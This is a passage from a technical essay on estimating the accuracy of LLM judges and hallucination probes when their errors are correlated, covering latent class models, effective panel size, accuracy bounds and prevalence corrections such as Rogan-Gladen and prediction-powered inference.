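The largest studies compare models that answer the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33% if they picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. After allowing for accuracy and other traits, two models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on HuggingFace. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when different companies had built them.

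Random guessing is a weak baseline, since some wrong options attract almost everyone. Some answer keys may also be wrong, in which case the better models would agree on the right answer and appear to share an error. More importantly for probes, the measure is uninformative for yes-or-no labels. If two labellers are both wrong about whether an entity is invented, they must have given the same answer, so the figure would always be 100%. The relevant measure for such labels is how often both are wrong on the same item, which these percentages don't show.

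Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but its observed agreement accounts for the probability each model gives to every option, and its chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach. With yes-or-no answers and no probabilities, the observed agreement is the share of items on which both are right or both are wrong. CAPA would then be 0 for the hypothetical judge and probe with independent errors, and 0.67 for the pair with shared errors. It would be a convenient summary for probe papers, but it pools the two true classes, so readers can't recover c₁ and c₀ from it.

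Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for true accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41%.

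These results are about a judge and the model whose answers it grades, which for a hallucination probe are Claude and Llama. If the two share false beliefs, Claude will miss some of Llama's hallucinations, which lowers the judge's sensitivity. The results don't show whether the probe misses the same hallucinations.

Other studies compare judges with each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average was 0.39, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The judges shared a tendency to report contradictions between statements where there were none, and such errors made up about half of those 51 items.

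Rao and Callison-Burch studied a pair somewhat closer to a judge and a probe. They compared three language-model judges with Jev, the commercial model that chooses among fixed answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors from seven datasets, 84 in all, the judges gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). Rao and Callison-Burch estimated the agreement expected by chance from how often each judge gave that wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. The estimate was 50.3%. Because the comparison holds the human label fixed, it is close to a test of conditional independence.

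The 96% covers only the errors about which Jev was most confident, so it overstates how much the errors overlap overall. Across all of Jev's errors, the judges repeated its answer 9 to 34 points more often than the baseline, depending on the dataset. Some of the errors may also be mistakes in the human labels. On the datasets with several human raters, the raters had disagreed about 62 of the 72 items.

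A second model of the same type, Perplexity's Decider, gave a similar result: 86.5% of verdicts repeated its confident errors, compared with an expected 47.9%. Its released training code labels some examples with a model from the same family as one of the three judges, which may have contributed to the overlap. But on one dataset, essays by language learners, the rate was at or below the expected level.

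None of these studies compares a judge with a probe. Jev and the Decider read text, as the judges do, but a probe reads another model's activations, so it could share fewer of the judge's errors. It could also share more if it learned from the judge's labels. To measure this, a researcher would need items whose true labels are known. They would compare how often the probe flags negative items that the judge wrongly flagged with how often it flags the other negative items. They would then compare how often it misses positive items that the judge missed with how often it misses the other positive items.

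### A possible sign of shared errors

Obeso and colleagues' published figures allow a rough test of whether their probes share Claude's errors. This calculation is not in their paper. If the errors were independent, a probe's AUC against Claude's labels could not exceed (PPV + NPV)/2. On the LongFact prompts, the AUC was 0.87 for the linear probe and 0.90 for the probe with adapters.

The researchers score the probe only on entities that Claude picked out, and in the check with planted errors, Claude labelled every planted error among those correctly. The appropriate sensitivity for the test labels is therefore 100%, and the highest score an independent probe could reach is (1 + PPV)/2, which depends on how many of the entities are invented. Using Claude's overall rates from the check would seem to rule out independence. Claude found 80.6% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of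 unchanged entities, and with those rates no independent probe could score above about 0.82 at any prevalence. But the 80.6% counts errors that Claude never picked out, and the probe isn't scored on such entities.

| Entities truly invented | Entities labelled hallucinated | Highest AUC for an independent probe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 0.71 |
| 20% | 33% | 0.81 |
| 30% | 41% | 0.87 |
| 40% | 49% | 0.90 |
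| 50% | 58% | 0.93 |

Obeso and colleagues have released their datasets, so anyone can count the entities labelled hallucinated. If these entities make up less than about 41% of the test set, even a perfect probe could not have matched the linear probe's score if the labelling errors were independent of the probe. For the probe with adapters, the threshold is about 50%. On the other half of the test set, which uses the researchers' additional prompts, the probe with adapters scored 0.93, which gives a threshold of 56%.

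The prompts were meant to produce many invented entities, so shares this high are possible. But the thresholds assume a perfect probe. If the linear probe's true AUC were 0.90, more than 60% of the entities would have to be invented for independence to hold.

Another possibility is that Claude's false-alarm rate of 15.8% doesn't apply to ordinary answers. If 20% of the entities were invented, a perfect independent probe could reach 0.87 if Claude's rate were about 9%, and 0.90 if it were about 6%. The planted test may have exaggerated the rate, because Claude judged each entity in context, and a planted wrong date could make the correct name next to it look wrong too. But ordinary answers are probably harder to check than facts from Wikipedia, which would raise the rate and lower the score a perfect probe could reach.

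If the rate is roughly right and inventions are not that common, the probes must score Claude's false alarms higher than other true statements. That could happen without the probes copying Claude's errors, because obscure facts are hard for Llama as well as Claude. A probe trained on perfect labels might give the surveyor a high score if Llama's activations show that the name is unfamiliar. Or the probe could have learned from Claude's labels to treat obscurity as a sign of invention.

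One of Obeso and colleagues' experiments bears on the second explanation. They trained some linear probes only on trivia questions, which are labeled by comparing each answer with a known one, so these probes couldn't learn how Claude labels obscure facts. On long answers, with Claude's labels as the reference, the trivia-trained probes scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, and more training data did not close the gap. On trivia questions, the probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 of the trivia-trained ones. Obeso and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of text, and long answers surely require something that trivia doesn't teach. But learning Claude's labeling habits would produce the same pattern, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

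The probes have learned more than those habits. On mathematics problems, where the reference is again a known answer, the linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.86 and the best method without training scored 0.79, but on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B the untrained method was slightly ahead. The probes did about as well on medical questions absent from their training data as on LongFact, but this result is less informative because Claude also provided the labels for those questions.

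Some sharing therefore seems likely, but its extent matters a great deal. Suppose the linear probe can't tell Claude's false alarms from real inventions at all. Its scores for the two groups then have the same distribution, and the 0.87 is really its AUC for separating either group from the true statements that Claude labelled correctly. Those make up 84.2% of all true statements. Against the other 15.8%, the probe does no better than chance, so its true AUC is

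0.842 × 0.87 + 0.158 × 0.5 = 0.81

By the same reasoning, the 0.90 for the probe with adapters becomes 0.84. The published scores are also consistent with independent errors, in which case the true values would be 0.92 and 0.97 if half of the entities were invented.

The planted-error texts could help to settle this, because we know which of their statements are true. Researchers could run Llama over the texts and check whether the probe flags the true statements that Claude wrongly flagged more often than it flags the other true statements. If it does, they could repeat the check with a second probe that never trained on Claude's labels. If the second probe flags the statements Claude got wrong as often as the first did, those statements are likely just hard. If it flags them less often, the first probe has probably learned some of Claude's mistakes.

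## Estimating accuracy with no trusted labels

A researcher needs items whose true labels are known to check directly whether a probe shares its judge's errors, and often there are none. Since 1980, epidemiologists have had methods for estimating error rates without such items, using only how often several labellers agree. Statisticians call these methods latent class models because they treat each item's true label as a hidden class.

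### Two tests in two populations

A table of one judge's labels against one probe's predictions provides three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns even when the errors are independent. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved this by applying both tests in two populations with different prevalences. If the tests' error rates are the same in both populations, the second population adds three numbers but only one unknown, its own prevalence, which brings the totals to six numbers and six unknowns.

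Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One population came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

| Mantoux | Tine | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 14 | 887 |
| Positive | Negative | 4 | 31 |
| Negative | Positive | 9 | 37 |
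| Negative | Negative | 528 | 367 |

The share of people who test positive is the false-positive rate plus π · J, where π is the prevalence and J is the test's Youden index. From the school to the sanatorium, this share rises by 66.2 percentage points for Mantoux and by 65.8 for Tine. Each rise equals the test's J times the difference in prevalence. Within each population, the covariance between the two tests is

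Cov = π(1 − π) · J_Mantoux · J_Tine

which comes to 0.024 in the school and 0.186 in the sanatorium. Dividing each covariance by the product of the two rises removes both J's. This leaves two equations with the two prevalences as the only unknowns:

π₁(1 − π₁)/(π₂ − π₁)² = 0.055 and π₂(1 − π₂)/(π₂ − π₁)² = 0.426

The solution gives a prevalence of 2.7% in the school and 71.7% in the sanatorium. It also gives a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 99.3% for the Mantoux test, and 96.9% and 98.4% for the Tine test. A second solution, with "sick" and "healthy" swapped, fits equally well. Hui and Walter rule it out by assuming that the established test is better than guessing.

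Part of the result, the miss rates, could be checked against 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture. Mantoux missed 3.0% of them and Tine missed 3.3%, close to the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. However, these patients came from the same published study as the sanatorium data.

The method works only if the prevalences differ, because otherwise both rises are zero and the calculation divides by zero. In *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock, the researchers planned to use slaughterhouse animals and live animals as the two populations, but they found similar prevalence in both and had to merge them. Estimates can also be very imprecise. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, describes an application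 to 411 American trials for burglary and car theft, with the trial judge and the jury as the two tests. The estimated rate at which trial judges would convict the innocent was 0.0%, with a standard error of 40 percentage points.

The other two assumptions are that each test's error rates are the same in both populations and that the two tests err independently. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests don't fit that description well.

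The data can't show whether the Hui-Walter method's assumptions are violated, because its six unknowns can usually be chosen to fit the six observed numbers exactly. If the hypothetical judge and probe with heavily shared errors were also tested on a second population in which half of the entities are invented, the method would estimate the probe's sensitivity at 88% and its specificity at 97%, when the true values are 80% and 90%. It would estimate the judge's sensitivity at 99% and its specificity at 98%, when both are 90%.

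### Three labellers in one population

A third labeller can replace the second population. Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible combinations, which give seven independent frequencies. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence and each labeller's two error rates.

AI researchers usually call this approach the Dawid-Skene model, after a 1979 paper on the error rates of observers. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) describes the model as treating the true label as hidden, giving each annotator their own error rates, and assuming that annotators err independently. Researchers usually fit the model with the EM algorithm, which starts from a guess at the error rates and computes how likely each item is to be positive. It then re-estimates the error rates as if those probabilities were correct, and repeats both steps until the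 estimates stabilise.

With three labellers there is also a direct solution. Pepe and Janes (2007), in *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived formulas that show how the estimates depend on the associations between pairs of tests and among all three. The idea is easiest to see in covariances. For judges A and B and a probe P with independent errors, each pair has the covariance π(1 − π) times its two J's, so

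Cov(A,B) · Cov(A,P) / Cov(B,P) = π(1 − π) · J_A²

The prevalence comes from the three-way association t, which is the average product of the three labels' deviations from their means:

t² / [Cov(A,B) · Cov(A,P) · Cov(B,P)] = (1 − 2π)² / [π(1 − π)]

Labeller A's sensitivity is then its share of positive labels plus (1 − π) · J_A, and its false-alarm rate is that share minus π · J_A. The same formulas apply to the other two labellers, each with its own share and J.

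Suppose all three labellers are 80% accurate on both invented and real entities, and half of the entities are invented. Each labeller then has J = 0.6. If their errors are independent, each pair of labellers has a covariance of 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.09. The formula gives J² = 0.09/0.25 = 0.36, which matches the true J of 0.6.

Now let the two judges share errors, with a conditional covariance of 0.06 in both classes. This adds 0.06 to Cov(A,B), which becomes 0.15, and leaves the other two covariances at 0.09. By symmetry t is zero, so the model still gets the prevalence right. But its accuracy estimates are wrong:

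J_A² = (0.15 × 0.09/0.09)/0.25 = 0.60, so J_A = 0.77 and judge A appears 89% accurate

J_P² = (0.09 × 0.09/0.15)/0.25 = 0.216, so J_P = 0.46 and the probe appears 73% accurate

The model gives judges A and B the same accuracy estimate and the probe a much lower one, even though all three are equally accurate. The table shows this for a set of 1,000 entities, where 1 means "invented".

| Judge A | Judge B | Probe | Items | Truly invented | Invented, according to the model |
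|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 290 | 280 | 288 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 | 70 | 105 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 40 | 37 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 40 | 37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 13 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 110 | 40 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 290 | 10 | 2 |

The model reproduces the fourth column exactly, so no test of fit could detect that it divides the items incorrectly. When both judges flag an entity and the probe doesn't, the probe is right in 40 of 110 cases. The model estimates about 5 of 110 because it counts the judges' agreement as two independent pieces of evidence.

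If the probe shares errors with judge A instead, the 0.15 moves to Cov(A,P). The probe and judge A then appear 89% accurate, and judge B's estimated accuracy drops to 73%. So the model gives higher accuracy estimates to any two labellers that err together, and a probe trained on one judge's labels could easily be in such a pair. Pepe and Janes say the estimates are reasonable under independence but "clearly have no basis when it fails".

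### What the hidden class stands for

Nothing in a latent class model ties the hidden class to the property that the researcher has in mind. Spencer shows why this tends to make the estimates too favourable, building on a result that Uebersax published in 1988. Call the hidden class U, and suppose that a test's result depends on the truth D only through U. Then

P(T=1 | D=0) = (1 − w) · P(T=1 | U=0) + w · P(T=1 | U=1)

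where w is the share of truly negative items that fall in the hidden positive class. A test that works at all is positive more often when U = 1, so the true false-positive rate on the left can't be lower than P(T=1 | U=0), which is what the model reports. The same argument applies to misses.

Two of Spencer's examples have a reliable reference for comparison. In the first, from Pepe and Janes, 666 people took three hearing tests.

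| Hearing test | Sensitivity: actual | Sensitivity: model | Specificity: actual | Specificity: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 84.1% | 59.9% | 87.1% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 76.2% | 64.0% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 75.1% | 89.8% | 46.3% | 68.8% |

According to the model, the first test is a fairly good one, with a J of 0.71. Its real J is 0.26.

In the other example, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three ways whether they had ever received a D or an F. The model estimated that the first question missed 2.1% of those who had, but university records showed that it missed 26.2%. People who forget or hide a bad grade presumably do so however the question is worded, so the hidden class was closer to the graduates who admit to a bad grade than to all those who received one.

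Spencer's result assumes that the truth affects a test only through the hidden class. The probe in the example of the two judges breaks this assumption, since its verdicts follow the truth even where both judges are wrong. The result is therefore consistent with that example, where the model makes the probe look worse than it is. The estimate can understate the accuracy of an independent probe and overstate that of labellers that all depend on the same flawed cue.

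Adding more labellers only partly helps. With four, there are 15 observed numbers and nine unknowns, so a researcher can test whether the model fits. But this only tests whether the labellers err independently given some hidden class. If every labeller judged an entity only by whether the web mentions it, with its own random errors, the model would fit perfectly even with a hundred labellers. Its hidden class would be entities that leave no trace online, including the county surveyor.

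Other critics focus on how hard such failures are to notice. Spencer cites Albert and Dodd (2004) on how hard it is in practice to identify models that allow for shared errors. Van Smeden and colleagues found that tests of fit can miss violations large enough to matter. Schofield and colleagues (2021) showed that hidden states other than having or not having the disease can bias a two-state model without any visible misfit.

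The defence is that any estimate without trusted labels depends on some assumption about errors, and that in these models the assumption is at least explicit. Sometimes there are good reasons to believe the assumption. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* analyses four tests for a disease of sheep and goats. Two of the tests measure the same biological process, so the researchers allowed their errors to be correlated. They did the same for the other two, a genetic test and a bacterial culture, and assumed independence only between the two pairs. Pepe and Janes ask for this kind of justification, based on a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how each test produces its results.

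### Models that allow shared errors

The most direct way to allow for shared errors is to add a covariance for each pair of labellers in each true class. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) credits this extension to Vacek. It also describes latent trait models, which give each item a hidden difficulty that affects all the labellers, and multivariate probit models, which estimate a separate correlation for each pair. Researchers use latent trait models far more often, although multivariate probit models are more flexible, particularly with four or more labellers.

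The number of unknowns grows quickly as the model becomes more flexible. A model of J labellers (J is a count here, not Youden's index) has J² + J + 1 unknowns if it includes two error rates for each labeller, the prevalence, and a covariance for every pair in each class. The labels provide 2ᴶ − 1 independent frequencies to estimate them from.

| Labellers | Observed numbers | Unknowns if independent | Unknowns with all pairwise covariances |
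|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |

It takes five labellers for the number of observed values to reach the number of unknowns in the last column, and even then no values are left over to test the fit. With fewer labellers, a researcher has to decide in advance which pairs share errors. The livestock study, with two dependent pairs, has 13 unknowns and 15 observed values. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends basing this choice on knowledge of how the tests work. That knowledge is limited for language models because developers rarely publish their training data.

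### How many independent votes a panel holds

Many evaluations use a panel of judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. How much they cancel depends on the average correlation ρ between the errors of two judges. If k judges are worth n independent ones, then

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

This formula comes from survey sampling, where people in the same household or town give similar answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies it to nine language models from seven families, each judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. A judgment counted as an error if it disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Hossain and colleagues measured errors against trusted preference labels on 1,133 pairs of answers.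 They used five open-weight models with two prompts each, making ten judges. The average correlation was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

As k grows, n approaches 1/ρ, so no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6 independent ones in the first study or 4.9 in the second.

These figures describe how much averaging reduces random variation, and Hossain and colleagues warn that they don't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured that accuracy separately, comparing the real panel with simulated judges that had the same error rates at each level of difficulty but made independent errors. The simulated majority was right about 94% of the time. The real majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. When all nine real judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The sample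 deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, which probably raised the correlation between the judges' errors, but on two other datasets the panel was still equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent votes.

The Dawid-Skene model, together with accuracy-weighted voting, recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy. This is expected, because both methods treat agreement between similar judges as independent evidence.

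The measured correlations also show how far off the three-labeller model could be. The table repeats the example with two judges and an independent probe, all 80% accurate, but uses correlations from these two studies.

| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Judges appear | Probe appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier judge and an open-weight judge | 0.07 | 82% | 78% |
| Ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 85% | 76% |
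| Nine judges from seven families | 0.39 | 89% | 73% |
| Three frontier judges from different companies | 0.56 | 92% | 71% |

The last row is the most worrying for anyone planning to use the best available models. In Hossain and colleagues' test, those three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, averaged 92% accuracy, but together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

### Asking the same judge again

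Repeating a question is easier than adding judges. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models decide whether an answer matched a reference answer. They used 250 items and three prompts, with ten repeats per item. On the balanced half of their benchmark, repeated ratings of an item had a correlation of 0.50 to 0.93, so ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

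They then fitted a latent class model that treats the ten ratings as independent. Across 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, its 95% interval for the false-alarm rate never contained the rate calculated from human labels. The latent class model underestimated the sum of the two error rates every time, typically by 0.31. It can't distinguish a judge that gives the same wrong answer ten times from one that is consistently correct, so its estimated error rates are low.

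Zhang and Martinez's alternative is a beta-binomial model. Each item has its own probability of a "yes", drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is the judge's average for the item's true class. The model estimates one extra number, the correlation, and generally needs at least five ratings per item. On the balanced half of the benchmark, its 95% intervals for the prevalence and the false-alarm rate contained the human-label values about 90% of the time.

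This is a large improvement, but part of it comes from much wider intervals, and some of the bias remains. In simulations with ten ratings and a correlation of 0.75, the model still underestimated a true total error rate of 0.25 by 0.10. Many of the real correlations were at least that high. How the model separates true from false items also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, because ratings from one judge contain no outside evidence about which of its confident answers are wrong.

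### Combining several models

Egami and Shin assume that judges err independently only among items with the same true label and the same observed features, such as length, topic or difficulty. If two judges both stumble on obscure names, and the analysis includes a good measure of obscurity, their shared stumbles no longer violate the assumption. From the labellers' agreement, the method estimates each labeller's hit rate η₁ and false-alarm rate η₀ for items with given features. It then replaces each label X with

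M = (X − η₀)/(η₁ − η₀)

which on average equals the true label, and combines products of these values across labellers so that small mistakes in the estimated rates largely cancel.

They tested it on 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials, for which experts had recorded whether each one accused local officials of wrongdoing. They wanted to estimate how such accusations relate to whether a complaint gets reported upward. With expert labels, the coefficient was −1.04. With labels from only one of three language models, it ranged from −1.87 to −0.39, depending on the model. The combined estimate was −0.84, and over repeated resampling its 95% intervals contained the expert figure 86% of the time. Intervals from a method that also used 500 expert labels contained it 98% of the time.

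A result of 86% is respectable for a method that uses no trusted labels, especially as two of the three labellers were GPT models. Egami and Shin recommend combining different model families and treating related models as one group. They note that the independence assumption can't be tested from the data with exactly three labellers. The approach also depends on finding the right features. When Zhang and Martinez asked judges to rate each item's difficulty, accounting for those ratings removed at most 35% of the excess variation in the judges' answers, and usually much less.

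In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) model the dependence between judges. They use an Ising model, which gives each judge a tendency to vote "yes" and each pair of judges a tendency to vote together. In the most general version, both tendencies can differ between true and false items. The researchers prove that a method that assumes independence can keep making mistakes even with infinitely many judges, each better than chance.

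With six judges and no labels for training, the general version was right on 90% of items in a test of relevance, 79% in a test of toxicity and 68% in a test of summaries. Weighted voting reached 82%, 72% and 61%. So, at least on these datasets and with a thousand or more items to learn from, modelling dependence between judges can recover accuracy that the methods in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* could not. But choosing better labels is a different task from estimating error rates, and Balasubramanian and colleagues don't report whether the error rates in their fitted models match the judges' real ones, which someone scoring a probe would need to know.

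### Bounds without independence

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, drop the independence assumption and show that the labels alone then can't narrow down the prevalence. Any labels a panel produces could be unrelated to the truth, so any prevalence from 0 to 100% fits the data. This is still true if we assume only that positive items get at least as many "yes" votes as negative ones.

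Outside information about accuracy does. If a judge has a sensitivity of at least a and a specificity of at least b, and labels a share m of items positive, then

(m + b − 1)/b ≤ π ≤ m/a

In a test on toxic text, GPT-4 labelled 56.2% of items toxic. Based on its accuracy on a validation set, the true prevalence could be between 50% and 71%. Experts labelled 65% of items toxic. Adding two weaker models didn't narrow the range, but keeping only the number of votes, and not which model cast each one, widened it to between 35% and 73%.

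Similar reasoning gives bounds on a probe's accuracy if the researcher knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Both are 90% in the example of 1,000 entities with heavily shared errors. The judge labels 260 entities as invented, and its error rates imply that 200 entities are invented, including 180 of those 260. The probe leaves 42 of the 260 unflagged, so it must catch at least 138 of the 180. It could also catch all 200, including the 20 that the judge missed. Its sensitivity is therefore between 69% and 100%. Since it flags 240 entities in total, its specificity is between 87% and 95%. The true values, 80% and 90%, fall within these ranges.

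With independent errors, the same calculation gives a sensitivity between 36% and 86%. That range is wide, and a researcher with good reason to believe the errors are independent could narrow it. But these bounds hold whatever errors the probe and the judge share, and they could be a useful check on a more precise estimate. They require the judge's error rates, which have to come from trusted labels.

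### Whether judges and probes can meet the assumptions

A second judge from another company is not enough, because the two judges' errors may still be correlated. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the average error correlation was 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between judges within Google's Gemini family. Pairing a frontier judge with an open-weight one reduced the correlation to 0.07, although the open-weight judges were only about 66% accurate. These judges were choosing the better of two answers, and the results may differ for fact-checking. In fact-checking, the source of evidence probably matters more than the model, so a judge with access to paper archives could add more than another judge that searches the web. Egami and Shin suggest using human annotators as one of the groups, even if they are less accurate than the models, as long as they don't see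 the other labels.

Pairing a probe with the judge is closer to Hui and Walter's pairing of an X-ray with a blood test, because the probe reads activations and the judge reads text. Training the probe on the judge's labels makes their errors less independent. Training it on trivia questions with known answers, as Obeso and colleagues did with some of their probes, would stop it from copying the judge, but both could still fail on obscure names.

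A second set of prompts easily meets the requirement of different prevalence, since questions about obscure court cases produce more inventions than questions about capital cities. But a judge that can't find evidence probably also raises more false alarms on the obscure cases, so its error rates change along with the prevalence. GPT-5 mini's false-alarm rate, for example, was lower on one set of long answers than on short questions. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that a judge's error rates in grading records of an AI agent's actions don't in general carry over to another agent.

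Even a moderate change in the judge's accuracy between the two sets of prompts can bias the estimates. Suppose a probe has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on both sets, and its errors are independent of the judge's. Inventions make up 20% of the first set and 50% of the second. The judge's sensitivity is 90% on both sets, but its specificity falls from 90% on the first to 80% on the second. The Hui-Walter method then estimates the judge's specificity at 93%, higher than its true value on either set, and the probe's sensitivity at 70% instead of 80%.

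Giving the same prompts to a stronger and a weaker model might work better. The weaker model would invent more, but the topics would be the same, so evidence would be equally hard for the judge to find. The stronger model's inventions could still be harder to spot, and someone would have to check a sample from each model before relying on the result.

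## Correcting scores with a small set of trusted labels

With a few hundred careful human labels, researchers can measure how the judge and probe err instead of assuming it. How they should use the labels depends on what they want to estimate. They might want to know how often a behaviour occurs, such as the share of a model's answers that contain an invented fact, or how accurate a method is, such as the share of inventions that a probe catches. A correction that works for the behaviour's frequency can leave the estimate of the method's accuracy as wrong as before.

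### How often a behaviour occurs

Suppose a judge flags a share p of a model's answers as hallucinated. With π for the true share, p consists of correct catches and false alarms:

p = π · Se_R + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R)

Solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp_R − 1) / (Se_R + Sp_R − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen introduced this estimator in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), where they warn that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is.

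As a judge on TruthfulQA, GPT-5 mini has a sensitivity of 99.5% and a specificity of 91.5%. If a judge with these rates flags 15% of answers, the estimated hallucination rate is (0.15 − 0.085)/0.91, or about 7%. Of every 1,000 answers, the judge flags 71 that are hallucinated and 79 that are not.

If the judge flags less than 8.5% of answers, the estimated hallucination rate is negative, because a judge with this false-alarm rate should flag 8.5% even when none is hallucinated. A slightly negative estimate may be due to chance, but a clearly negative one means the error rates don't apply to these answers.

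The formula also fails when the judge's verdict is unrelated to the behaviour. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded check. For other defects, its sensitivity was zero and its specificity 100%, so the formula gives 0/0.

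The judge's error rates are themselves estimates, and a confidence interval has to allow for that. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the variance

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² · Sp_R(1 − Sp_R)/m₀ + π² · Se_R(1 − Se_R)/m₁] / J_R²

where n is the number of items with only a judge label, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of trusted negatives and positives. More judge labels shrink only the first term. In simulations with 1,000 judge labels and 200 trusted ones, the 95% intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time at every prevalence. Intervals around the judge's raw share almost never did, except near the prevalence where its misses and false alarms cancel.

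Sometimes a researcher only needs to know whether a rate is below a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the rate measured from the judge's labels, then lower it to allow for chance. For the judge above, a limit of 10% becomes 0.085 + 0.91 × 0.10 = 17.6%. If the judge has labelled 10,000 answers and its error rates are estimated from 200 trusted labels, the safety margin is about three percentage points, so a measured rate of 15% doesn't pass. If the error rates were known exactly, the margin would be only 0.6 points and 15% would pass.

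### Prediction-powered inference

Another approach skips the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average over the whole test set and adds the average correction that people made on the trusted items:

estimate = average of R over all items + average of (D − R) over trusted items

Suppose a judge flags 15% of 10,000 answers as hallucinations, and people check another 200 answers drawn at random from the same source. The judge flags 32 of those 200, but people find 14 hallucinations. The average correction is (14 − 32)/200, or −9 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the hallucination rate is 6%. This estimate is right on average whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the answers people check are a random sample from the same source.

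A tuned version decides how much weight the judge deserves:

estimate = average of D over trusted items + λ · (average of R over the rest − average of R over trusted items)

Setting λ = 1 gives the plain version, and λ = 0 uses only the trusted labels. In the example the best λ is about 0.46, which gives 7% + 0.46 × (15% − 16%), or 6.5%. The estimate drops below 7% because the judge flagged slightly more of the trusted answers than of the rest, so the trusted sample probably contains slightly too many hallucinations.

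The variance formulas give these 95% intervals for the example, with a true share of 7.1%:

| Estimate from 200 trusted labels | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±4.2 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | ±3.8 points |
| Human labels alone | ±3.6 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±2.7 points |

With this judge, the plain version is slightly worse than ignoring the judge, because the judge's false alarms add more noise than its correct catches remove. Rogan-Gladen does worst because it uses the trusted labels only to measure the judge's error rates. It doesn't also use them to estimate the true share directly, though 14 hallucinations in a random 200 are already substantial evidence of that share.

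Chen, Lu and colleagues proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) that plain prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen in large samples for any imperfect judge that beats guessing. For yes-or-no labels, the tuned version of prediction-powered inference reaches the lowest variance possible. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the tuned version.

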